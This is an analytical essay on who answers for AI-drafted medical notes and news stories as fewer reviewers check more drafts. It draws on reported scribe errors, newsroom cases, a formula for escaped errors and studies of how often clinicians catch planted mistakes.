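# Who answers for AI-drafted work when fewer people check and sign it

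## What it means to sign off on work a machine drafted

When a named person signs off on a draft, they approve it for publication or for the record and accept responsibility for it. The signer may be a doctor who signs a clinic note or a reporter whose byline appears on a story. For most of the history of both professions, the signer had usually written the text or worked closely with whoever did. Language models now write many of these drafts, and the signer may first see the text when it is ready for approval. Most of the evidence on what happens next comes from newsrooms and clinics.

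A healthy man in his mid-twenties, a patient at a doctors' practice in London, received an invitation to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025) reported in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the man's medical record contained a summary labelled as the work of "Annie AI". Annie, made by Anima Health, suggests summaries and codes for documents that arrive at a practice. The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and described chest pain from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

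Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a medical summariser at the practice had checked the summary and spotted the mistake, but got distracted while correcting it and saved the original. Noble called it a "one-off case of human error" and said that every document needs human review before anyone files it or acts on it. Another NHS worker thought such errors "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. The false entry presumably led to the screening invitation, though nobody has proved this.

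### The chain from source to correction

The summariser's review worked, at least in that somebody saw the error, but the sign-off failed because someone clicked on the wrong version. It therefore helps to distinguish review from sign-off, and to set out all the steps a machine-drafted document goes through.

| Stage | Clinic with an AI scribe | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | The conversation between clinician and patient | A speech, a press release, a public record, another outlet's story |
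| Model draft | A visit note or a letter | An article or a summary |
| Review | The clinician reads and edits the draft | A reporter or editor reads, edits and checks facts |
| Sign-off | The clinician signs | An editor approves the story and a byline goes on it |
| Release | The note enters the record; letters go to other doctors | The outlet publishes |
| Correction | The clinician amends the record and sends a new letter | The outlet changes the text and adds a note |

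An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Is AI A-OK*, an Australian article on the legal side of these tools, describes how the software records the consultation, converts the speech to text, and then uses a predictive model to turn the text into a progress note, referral letter or report. Errors can therefore enter both when the software transcribes the speech and when it summarises the text.

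The detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that review catches. An error that remains after sign-off is an escaped error, and it gets removed only if somebody notices it in the finished document. The London patient learned of his because a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis. In Australia, Rebecca Green read in a letter from her urologist to her family doctor that she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken. Cockburn (2026) reports in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* that the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not explain the claim beyond some error in "dictation or transcription". Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told Cockburn that patients often find such errors only by chance and then struggle to get the record changed.

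A correction at the New York Times, one of many cases Tobitt (2026) collected in *AI in journalism*, shows the same chain. An AI tool summarised the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views from his public record and presented the summary as a quotation, in which he attacked "turncoats", a word he had not used. The reporter put the quotation in a story, and the paper published it and took more than two weeks to correct it. In their note, the editors located the failure at the review stage, writing that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned."

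### What a signature certifies

A signature or byline has traditionally certified that the signer wrote the work, checked it, and will answer for it. When one person writes the whole text, these are hard to separate. Writing a sentence is already a weak form of checking it, because the writer needs some reason to put it down, and whoever chose the words is the natural person to ask about them. When a model drafts the text, the sentences exist before the signer has any reason to believe them. Checking becomes a separate job that has to be done deliberately, and although a signer can skip it without any sign of this in the text, they must still answer for the work.

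Doctors were signing notes they had not written well before language models arrived, because they had human scribes. CMS runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Its 2018 fact sheet, *Medicare Signature Requirements*, defines a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Clinicians must sign an entry whoever wrote it, and need not record who transcribed it. If Medicare's reviewers cannot validate the signature, its contractors refuse the claim and start to recover the money. Under Noridian's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, guidance from one of those contractors, a clinician who signs a scribe's note affirms that it adequately documents the care. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a trade body's summary, a July 2025 update from CMS applied the signature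 requirement to records transcribed by artificial intelligence. The update also restricts rubber-stamp signatures to people who cannot sign by hand because of a disability.

So in a clinic, a signature still certifies that the clinician has checked the note and will answer for it, but it is much better at ensuring that someone answers for the note than that someone has checked it. LITFL's guide for clinicians, *AI Scribes for Clinical Practice*, says they are responsible for errors in the note and that vendors' contracts make this explicit. There can be less evidence that the checking took place. Ontario's auditor general found that doctors there do not have to confirm in the scribe software that they have verified a note, according to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an account of the report by the law firm Gluckstein.

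Journalism expected people to write what they signed for longer, but publishers now disagree about how much of the writing must be their own. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write an opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal and saw nothing to disclose: "My name is on the piece. It's my message." The paper's opinion editor defended the article as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. That same month, the Financial Times put a notice on a Harvard economist's column because the economist had used AI to condense a longer draft, which the paper's code forbids. Tobitt lists both cases. The Journal expected an outside contributor to stand behind the argument, while the Financial Times expected the contributor to be responsible for the writing as well.

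A byline can also certify none of the three. Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter at the Cleveland Plain Dealer, discovered that the paper's website had put her name on a story while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed it. The site called the byline an error and replaced her name with "Express Desk", a desk that uses AI tools and has staff review their output.

### Terms for the errors and for the blame

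A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is content in a draft that has no basis in its source. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes one from England, where an AI scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

An omission is something important in the source that the draft leaves out, even a single word. A scribe dropped the "null" from another patient's test result, which had read "null demyelination", meaning that the test had found none of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than fabrications. A careful reader can question the Prozac sentence because it is on the page, but to notice a missing instruction, the reviewer has to remember it or go back to the source. Some errors fit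 neither term well, such as when a scribe replaces one drug with another of similar name.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence that it is wrong. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), an article on scientific work, uses the term "automation complacency" for people's similar tendency to confirm automated systems' decisions when they should question them. Deveny described how this habit can develop in users of AI tools, who may check carefully for the first few weeks and then stop because they assume the output will be right.

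Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to others and answer for it, whether or not the law attaches a penalty. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be penalised for a harm. Green's urologist accounted for the mushroom letter by apologising, saying what she knew of the cause and correcting the letter. Whether she owed Green money is a question of liability, which the apology does not settle.

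The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding one responsible person when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the idea to Dennis Thompson, who wrote about it in 1980 in relation to public officials. In a recent example from book publishing, Rosenbaum (2026) recounts in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up. When a text is reviewed that many times, each reader can easily assume that checking the quotations was someone else's job.

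A responsibility gap exists when harm is done and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. That is a stronger claim than saying there is a problem of many hands, where responsible people may well exist but are hard to identify. Philosophers dispute whether true gaps ever occur.

Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a notice for a session with Elish from EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation.

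### Fewer people, or more drafts

Staffing can fall relative to output when an employer cuts people or gives the same people more drafts. If ten reviewers share a hundred drafts equally, either dismissing five reviewers or doubling the number of drafts raises the load from ten drafts per reviewer to twenty.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), a paper on AI agents in organisations, describes this pressure by comparing the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive (G) with the rate at which a human can meaningfully verify them (H). While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can engage with each decision. Once G exceeds H, the reviewer has less time for each one and verification gets worse. When G is far greater than H, approval is still formally required, but the reviewer relies on outward signs that a decision is probably all right.

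Newsroom examples are mostly of the first form, with staff cut and output maintained or increased. The digital publisher Brown Brothers Media bought several sites, and a Futurism investigation, summarised by Tobitt, found that dozens of their writers had lost their jobs and that generative AI had in effect replaced them. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that a single byline appeared on at least 52 articles at the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Waugh infers the heavy use of AI, but however the articles were produced, 52 in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes for each, including the time to find the story and check it.

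The second form is typical in clinics, where the clinician stays because somebody qualified has to see the patient, but the number of drafts grows. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that 40% of respondents to a November 2025 survey by Australia's college of general practitioners regularly used AI scribes, up from 22% in August 2024. A doctor who switches from typing every note to using a scribe has a machine draft to review for every visit it records, and perhaps a referral letter too, even if the number of patients stays the same.

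It is much less clear whether that number does change. Sean Stevens, a general practitioner in Perth who also advises a scribe company, told Cockburn that AI had not let him see more patients, though he ran on time more often. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, as saying that the time saved is partly understood but what that time makes possible is hardly understood at all.

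In other cases, the two forms can occur together. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe a multinational whose manager wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. They write that a report's writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer the rest. Now someone with a model can produce a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, and more than 80% of the effort falls on the reviewer, who sometimes has to "let it go". Overloaded experts may then resign, and junior colleagues who trust the model more may sign instead.

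### Two opposite failures

Sign-off can fail because no one can fairly be held responsible for the work. Before May 2026, Brown Brothers Media published articles under bylines that, by its own admission, did not identify real people. A reader with a complaint could take it to the company but not to an author. Naming a real person gives little more assurance if that person approves far more than anyone could read.

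Sign-off can also fail because the signer takes the blame for something they could not have caught. *Research with AI Agents* states that only those who are able to check can bear responsibility. Checking requires time and access to the source, and it is of little use without the power to change the text. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) says designers should look for gaps such as a reviewer who formally approves results they have no authority to modify. Durbin, a reporter, had even less control because she had never seen the story under her name. If it had libelled someone, readers would have blamed her.

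The London summariser falls somewhere between the two. They saw the error and could have fixed it, so "human error" fairly describes the last step. But that phrase leaves out the software that invented a heart condition and the process that let one distracted click put it on a patient's record. A sign-off process is hard to design because the obvious remedy for the first failure can cause the second. Requiring a name on every document ensures that there is someone to blame, but it doesn't give that person time to read the document.

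## How escaped errors grow when fewer people check more drafts

The number of errors that get past review depends on how many drafts there are, how many errors they contain, and how many of those errors the reviewers catch:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of drafts per day, p is the average number of errors per draft, and d is the detection rate. Each day, N × p errors go into review, and reviewers miss a share 1 − d of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses the same formula for fields such as patent examination and court filings, where anyone can submit documents for someone else to check.

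The number of reviewers does not appear in the formula, but it affects d, because d depends on t, the minutes available for each draft:

t = reviewers × review time per reviewer ÷ N

N therefore matters twice. More drafts bring in more errors, and they also leave less time to find each one.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A newsroom has eight reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking drafts, and it produces 144 drafts a day. That gives them 20 minutes per draft. Management then halves the team and doubles the output, so four reviewers share 288 drafts and have 5 minutes for each. One draft in twenty contains an error (p = 5%), both before and after the change. The detection rate follows this curve:

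d = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/8))

The curve starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off at 90%, because a reviewer would miss some errors however long they looked. The 8 sets how fast the curve rises. After 8 minutes, a reviewer has found about 63% of the errors they would ever find.

| Reviewers and drafts | Minutes per draft | Detection rate | Errors in drafts per day | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
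| 8 reviewers, 144 drafts | 20 | 83% | 7.2 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 reviewers, 144 drafts | 10 | 64% | 7.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 reviewers, 288 drafts | 10 | 64% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 reviewers, 288 drafts | 5 | 42% | 14.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Each reviewer's load has quadrupled, but escaped errors have risen almost sevenfold, from 1.3 a day to 8.4. Twice as many errors now go into review, and the share that reviewers miss has risen from 17% to 58%. With the smaller team and the larger output, p would have to fall from 5% to about 0.75% to bring escaped errors back to 1.3 a day.

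The two middle rows show the effects of the staff cut and the extra drafts separately. Either change alone leaves 10 minutes to check each draft, so a reader of one article faces the same risk in both cases. But doubling the drafts lets through twice as many errors in total as halving the staff.

The number of errors caught barely changes between the first row and the last. An editor who judged the process by how many mistakes the reviewers fixed would see about six a day both before and after the cuts. Naito makes the more general point that institutions can respond only to the errors they detect.

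### Why the first minutes matter most

The numbers in the curve are invented, but *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) takes its shape from work on search theory that Bernard Koopman published in 1946. If someone searches steadily with no idea where the target is, the chance that they still haven't found it decays exponentially. Early minutes of checking therefore catch more errors than later ones, and a cut from 20 minutes to 10 adds fewer missed errors than a cut from 10 to zero.

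Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, one of which Lijo had changed to be wrong. The reviewer could look up only a limited number of lines in the filings. It caught 32% of the wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure. These results fit a curve that flattens, but a straight line fitted nearly as well, and there were only 25 briefs at each limit.

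The evidence on human checkers shows that more errors escape when they have less time for each item, but not how quickly errors increase as that time shrinks. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Hiring can restore the lost review time, but Naito shows that the gain may not last. If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's argument is about institutions that cannot control how much work arrives, and it explicitly excludes a hospital with a fixed medical staff, which controls its own caseload. A newsroom also decides how much it publishes. If its reviewers have five minutes per draft, that is because somebody chose both the headcount and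 the number of articles.

### Losing the second reviewer

Many documents have two reviewers, such as a section editor and then a copy editor. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2), so laying off one of them makes escaped errors five times as common. But if they always miss the same errors, laying off one of them doesn't change how many errors escape.

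*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) measured where people fall between these extremes. It analysed data from 34 people who looked for a letter T among Ls and saw every display twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing the same T both times is the product of the two miss rates. If something about the display hides the T, a person who misses it once will miss it again. The results lay 20% of the way from the random prediction to the fixed one when the T stood apart from other letters, and 30% when it was in a cluster.

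With those figures, two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 7% to 9%, not 4%. Losing one reviewer would then let through two to three times as many errors. But results from one person looking twice at letters are a weak guide to how two people would check an article. Two editors may miss the same error for reasons unrelated to eyesight. If neither has the recording of an interview, for example, neither can tell that the draft left out half of an answer.

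They may also each assume that the other checked, as probably happened with *The Future of Truth*. If each of its five editorial rounds had caught even half of the remaining bad quotations, the manuscript would have needed more than 800 at the start for 26 to remain at the end.

An employer might replace the second person with a second AI model, but models share blind spots too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%, which still left over 40% undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different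 one. These models are now out of date, which affects the percentages more than the general point.

### Errors are easier to miss when they are rare

So far p and d have been separate, but people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the original experiments, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005, volunteers searched for targets in images resembling airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did.

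Later work has found the effect in professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport security staff among them. The effect also gets stronger as targets get rarer. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

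People can miss rare errors partly out of physical habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to do so faster, sometimes before they have properly looked. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses in attention. Either could plausibly happen to a doctor approving the thirtieth clean note of the day. Adding a colleague does not necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that an earlier team tried, six of which failed, including having two people search together.

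No one seems to have published a test of the prevalence effect on people checking prose for factual errors. The closest is probably *You shall not pass*, a set of experiments on spotting fake IDs. Participants made more mistakes on whichever kind of ID was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total. The effect could be weaker or stronger for clinic notes, because the reviewer does not know what an error will look like and has to understand the text to find it.

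Even at full strength, the effect does not cancel out the benefit of better drafts. In every 1,000 images from the 2005 study, the volunteers would have missed 35 targets when half of the images had one, 16 when a tenth did, and 3 when a hundredth did, because the number of targets fell faster than the share they missed rose. In the invented newsroom, cutting p to 0.75% might not be quite enough, since d could drop below 42% as errors became rare. In the worst case, where reviewers catch nothing, p would have to fall to about 0.43%.

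### Some real workloads

Five minutes per draft is close to what some real signers have. The Quartz reporter whose name was on 52 articles in a day had about nine minutes for each. Waugh estimates the output at around 20,000 words a day, mostly rewrites of material from other sources. Reading that much once, at an ordinary 240 words a minute, takes nearly an hour and a half. That leaves seven to eight minutes per article to find the story, produce the draft and compare it with the original.

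This does not mean the articles are full of mistakes. Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, points out that we can infer little about accuracy from volume alone, and that the AI-detection tests Press Gazette ran on three of the articles cannot prove how anyone wrote them. In the formula, we know N and an upper limit on t, but not p or d.

Fortune's Nick Lichtenberg has a lighter load. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* quotes a Wall Street Journal profile that says Lichtenberg has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories and produced more in six months than any colleague did in a year. He published seven on one Wednesday, which would average over an hour each in an eight-hour day, but a story about Disney's new chief executive took 10 minutes to get online. Lichtenberg says he checks facts against the original documents and contacts companies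 for comment, but admits that magazine fact-checkers are more thorough.

Daily News, a company that lets people run AI-written local papers, leaves the amount of review up to the editor. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, published in December 2026, a part-time contracts attorney spends four to six hours a day editing and publishing the San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland papers. Eleven of the company's 45 papers are labeled as having no local editor yet. The company uses AI to score articles, but only after publication.

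The most extreme example comes from health insurance and predates the current drafting tools. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) selected the claims, and the doctors signed off on them in batches. One doctor reportedly refused 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 2,000 hours, more than twice the number of hours in a month. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" in its motion to dismiss one of the resulting lawsuits, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. It also said the suits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company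 uses it.

In 2025 Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, let part of the plaintiffs' lawsuit against Cigna go ahead. Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and the company argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the algorithm. Drozd rejected a reading under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

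At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations state a plausible legal claim, so no court has yet found that the doctors failed to look at the files. The case was still in discovery in August 2026, when the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

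### Whether better drafts can make up for less checking

A defender of AI drafting could fairly object that the worked example holds p at 5%. Rushed reporters and tired doctors also make plenty of errors. If a language model makes far fewer, a newsroom could halve its reviewers, double its output and still publish fewer mistakes than before.

The formula shows how much better the drafts would have to be. Total escaped errors fall only if

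new p ÷ old p < (old N ÷ new N) × (old miss rate ÷ new miss rate)

where the miss rate is 1 − d. In the invented newsroom the right-hand side is ½ × (17% ÷ 58%), or about 0.15, so the AI's drafts would need less than a sixth of the errors in the old ones. If the number of drafts had tripled and nothing had happened to the detection rate, halving p would still leave half as many errors again.

This standard may be too strict. A patient cares whether their own note is right, not how many wrong notes the clinic produces. If the standard applies to each document instead of the total, the N terms drop out, and an error rate just under 1.5% would meet it in the example. The extra drafts may also be worth having even if a few contain mistakes. Chris Quinn, editor of the Cleveland Plain Dealer, says AI has let the paper cover Ohio counties it might otherwise have ignored.

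The drafts do seem good enough for at least one task. In Lijo's experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 of the briefs on company figures without introducing an error. At the costs Lijo had set, checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. After 140 such briefs, an error rate above about 2% is unlikely, so paying a reviewer would have wasted money. But copying numbers from standardised filings is much easier than summarising a conversation in which a patient mentions three drugs and has stopped taking one of them.

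Better drafts also don't always lead to fewer escaped errors, because people can use the improvement to spend less time checking. Lijo works out how long a reviewer should check each draft to minimise total time, including the time somebody later spends dealing with an escaped error. Say an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to fix, while one that escapes takes ten hours to deal with. The ideal reviewer then checks each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% are. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in them, so the better drafts save about 8 minutes each but readers get the same quality as before. Readers benefit only once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and at that point the ideal reviewer stops checking altogether.

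That reviewer knows the true error rate and can choose how long to spend, but a real one may have neither advantage. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, when 30% actually were, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was given the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The test involved no people, but an employer that overestimates its drafting tool can cause the same lack of checking across a whole department by allowing too few minutes per draft.

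The remaining errors may also be harder to find. A better model would probably not invent a "Health Hospital" in "Health City", but it might still write down the wrong dose, and a plausible but wrong dose takes longer to catch than an absurd address. The example's curve would then need a larger number in place of the 8, which lowers d at any given number of minutes.

So the case for fewer checks depends on knowing p, which requires checking a good sample of drafts thoroughly against their sources. Counting the corrections reviewers make in their ordinary work is a poor substitute. In the invented newsroom, corrections fell from about 4 per 100 drafts to about 2 after the cuts, even though the drafts contained just as many errors as before. A manager could easily mistake that fall for proof that the drafts had improved.

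## How often reviewers catch the errors in AI drafts

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, a researcher has to know which errors are in the drafts before anyone reviews them. Some researchers plant the errors, and others pay experts to compare each draft with its source. Both methods are slow, so the experiments are small, and nearly all of them involve doctors.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

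The most direct test is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit and "send" the replies.

Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses in a reply about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

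In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts, a detection rate of about 33%. At least 13 doctors missed each error, only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and just one corrected all four drafts. The invented newsroom in the previous section caught 42%, even with five minutes per draft.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% left the error in, so at least 20% edited the draft but missed the error. A manager looking at the software's logs would count those edited replies as reviewed.

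The experiment has limits. It included only four errors, all the doctors worked in one hospital system, and people may take less care when no patient is waiting for the answer. Every message also came with a draft, so the results can't show how many of the doctors would have thought of ketoacidosis without one. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if the prevalence effect applies to text, doctors using a tool that made fewer errors would miss an even larger share of them.

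Doctors may be more selective about AI drafts at work than they were in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. This is mildly reassuring, but Biro's doctors showed that an edited message can still contain the error.

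### Hospital and emergency notes

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency doctors in Seoul to write discharge notes for 50 past cases from scratch. After an hour's break, the doctors returned to the same cases and edited drafts from a small model built for the hospital.

An audit found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a claim that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This is a much better result than Biro's, but it rests on a single error. The doctors had also just written up the same patient themselves, so they had a fresh version of the facts to compare with the draft, which a doctor signing for a colleague's patient at the end of a shift does not have.

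The edited notes were not clearly better than the raw drafts. Three senior doctors, who did not know which note was which, scored the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited versions 4.38, and the notes written from scratch 4.20. The small gap between the first two disappeared when Song and colleagues counted only the first 50 cases that each rater scored. Most of the drafts had nothing serious to fix, so editing made little difference on average and helped mainly with the one note that described a splint that did not exist.

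The drafts also cut the median time per note from 69.5 seconds to 32, but a saving like that depends on how carefully people check. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than doctors who wrote their own. The trial had only 17 doctors, so the true effect could have been anything from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower.

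In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) collected two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The patient's own doctors wrote one and a model wrote the other. Ten residents (doctors in training) had 10 minutes to read each patient's record and then only 3 minutes to improve a summary, without knowing whether doctors or the model had written it. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

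Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs. They rated the model's versions more complete but slightly more prone to fabrication. The doctors' version had fewer fabrications in 26% of comparisons, and the model's version had fewer in 9.5%. Most of the differences were minor. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now.

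The study does not give a detection rate because nobody counted the fabrications before the residents started editing. The lighter editing is also ambiguous. Small and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's summaries were better, and the completeness ratings support this, but residents would also edit less if the fabricated details looked fine to them.

The tool used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could process so little text at once that it had to summarise its own summaries, and this often muddled the order of events. Newer models don't need that workaround, and the tool now links each fact to the note it came from, so the amount of fabrication the study found is a poor guide to current tools. The three-minute limit is still as realistic as it was then.

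Reviewers can still miss errors when they have more time. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the full source text and highlight anything important that the summaries had left out. In 38 reviews without software help, the clinicians spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each summary and found 50.4% of the omissions. In another 37 reviews, software highlighted passages that the summary had probably left out. The clinicians' own detection rate rose to 60.3%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

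The 50% figure probably understates the clinicians' performance. GPT-5 listed the omissions, using a human-written summary to judge what mattered. A clinician who noticed a missing fact but judged it unimportant would count as having missed it. When two clinicians marked up a sample of documents themselves, their lists of omissions overlapped only partly, with a score of 0.72 for consultations and 0.85 for hospital stays, where 1 would be full agreement.

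### Why careful people miss errors

Readers often judge how reliable the facts are by how well they are written. This works fairly well with human writers, because someone who is rushed or confused tends to write badly. It also worked with older transcription software, whose mistakes were often nonsense. One program turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", and in another error a patient was "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. A language model writes a wrong dose as fluently as a right one, so the reader can't tell from the prose which parts need closer checking.

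Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, explain this with the psychologists' distinction between slow, effortful thinking and quick, intuitive judgement. A doctor writing a note has to decide what matters and how it fits together, but a doctor reading a fluent note is inclined to accept it quickly. Small's results fit this account. The residents did not know which summaries came from a model, so if they did let more fabrications through, an "AI" label can't have been the reason. However, none of these experiments tested the idea directly by comparing a fluent draft with a clumsy one containing the same errors.

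People also start from the draft and change too little. In Seoul, the doctors' edited notes shared more wording with the model's drafts than with the notes they had written earlier about the same patients (0.83 against 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1). This was true of five of the six doctors. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because doctors have no reason to rewrite a sentence that is already right. The raters also preferred the edited notes. But a doctor who might have started the note with the patient's chest pain could leave it wherever the model put it.

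Anchoring on an AI's suggestion is more dangerous when the suggestion is wrong. In the classic experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to assess mammograms alongside AI suggestions, some of them incorrect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of nine studies of doctors and AI, reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were incorrect. This is a clear case of automation bias, since the radiologists had the images and the skill to read them. In another trial in the review, wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works. Sánchez rates both findings as preliminary because each comes from a single study with a limited design.

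People also check less carefully as a tool proves reliable. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Of the 20 doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, although nearly all of them had just sent at least one bad message. *To Believe or Not To Believe (2026)* had people check AI answers to questions about documents, and 70% of the answers were correct. People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.57. The correlation does not show which came first, because people who noticed no errors would also have reason to trust the tool.

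Checking may also get worse over time because reviewers lose practice. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted an AI tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something other than lost practice may explain the drop. Today's detection rates come from people who learned to write notes themselves, and if the same thing happens with writing, their successors might catch fewer errors.

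### Why omissions escape

Audits generally find that omissions are the most common error in AI-drafted notes. In *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because they leave nothing on the page to question.

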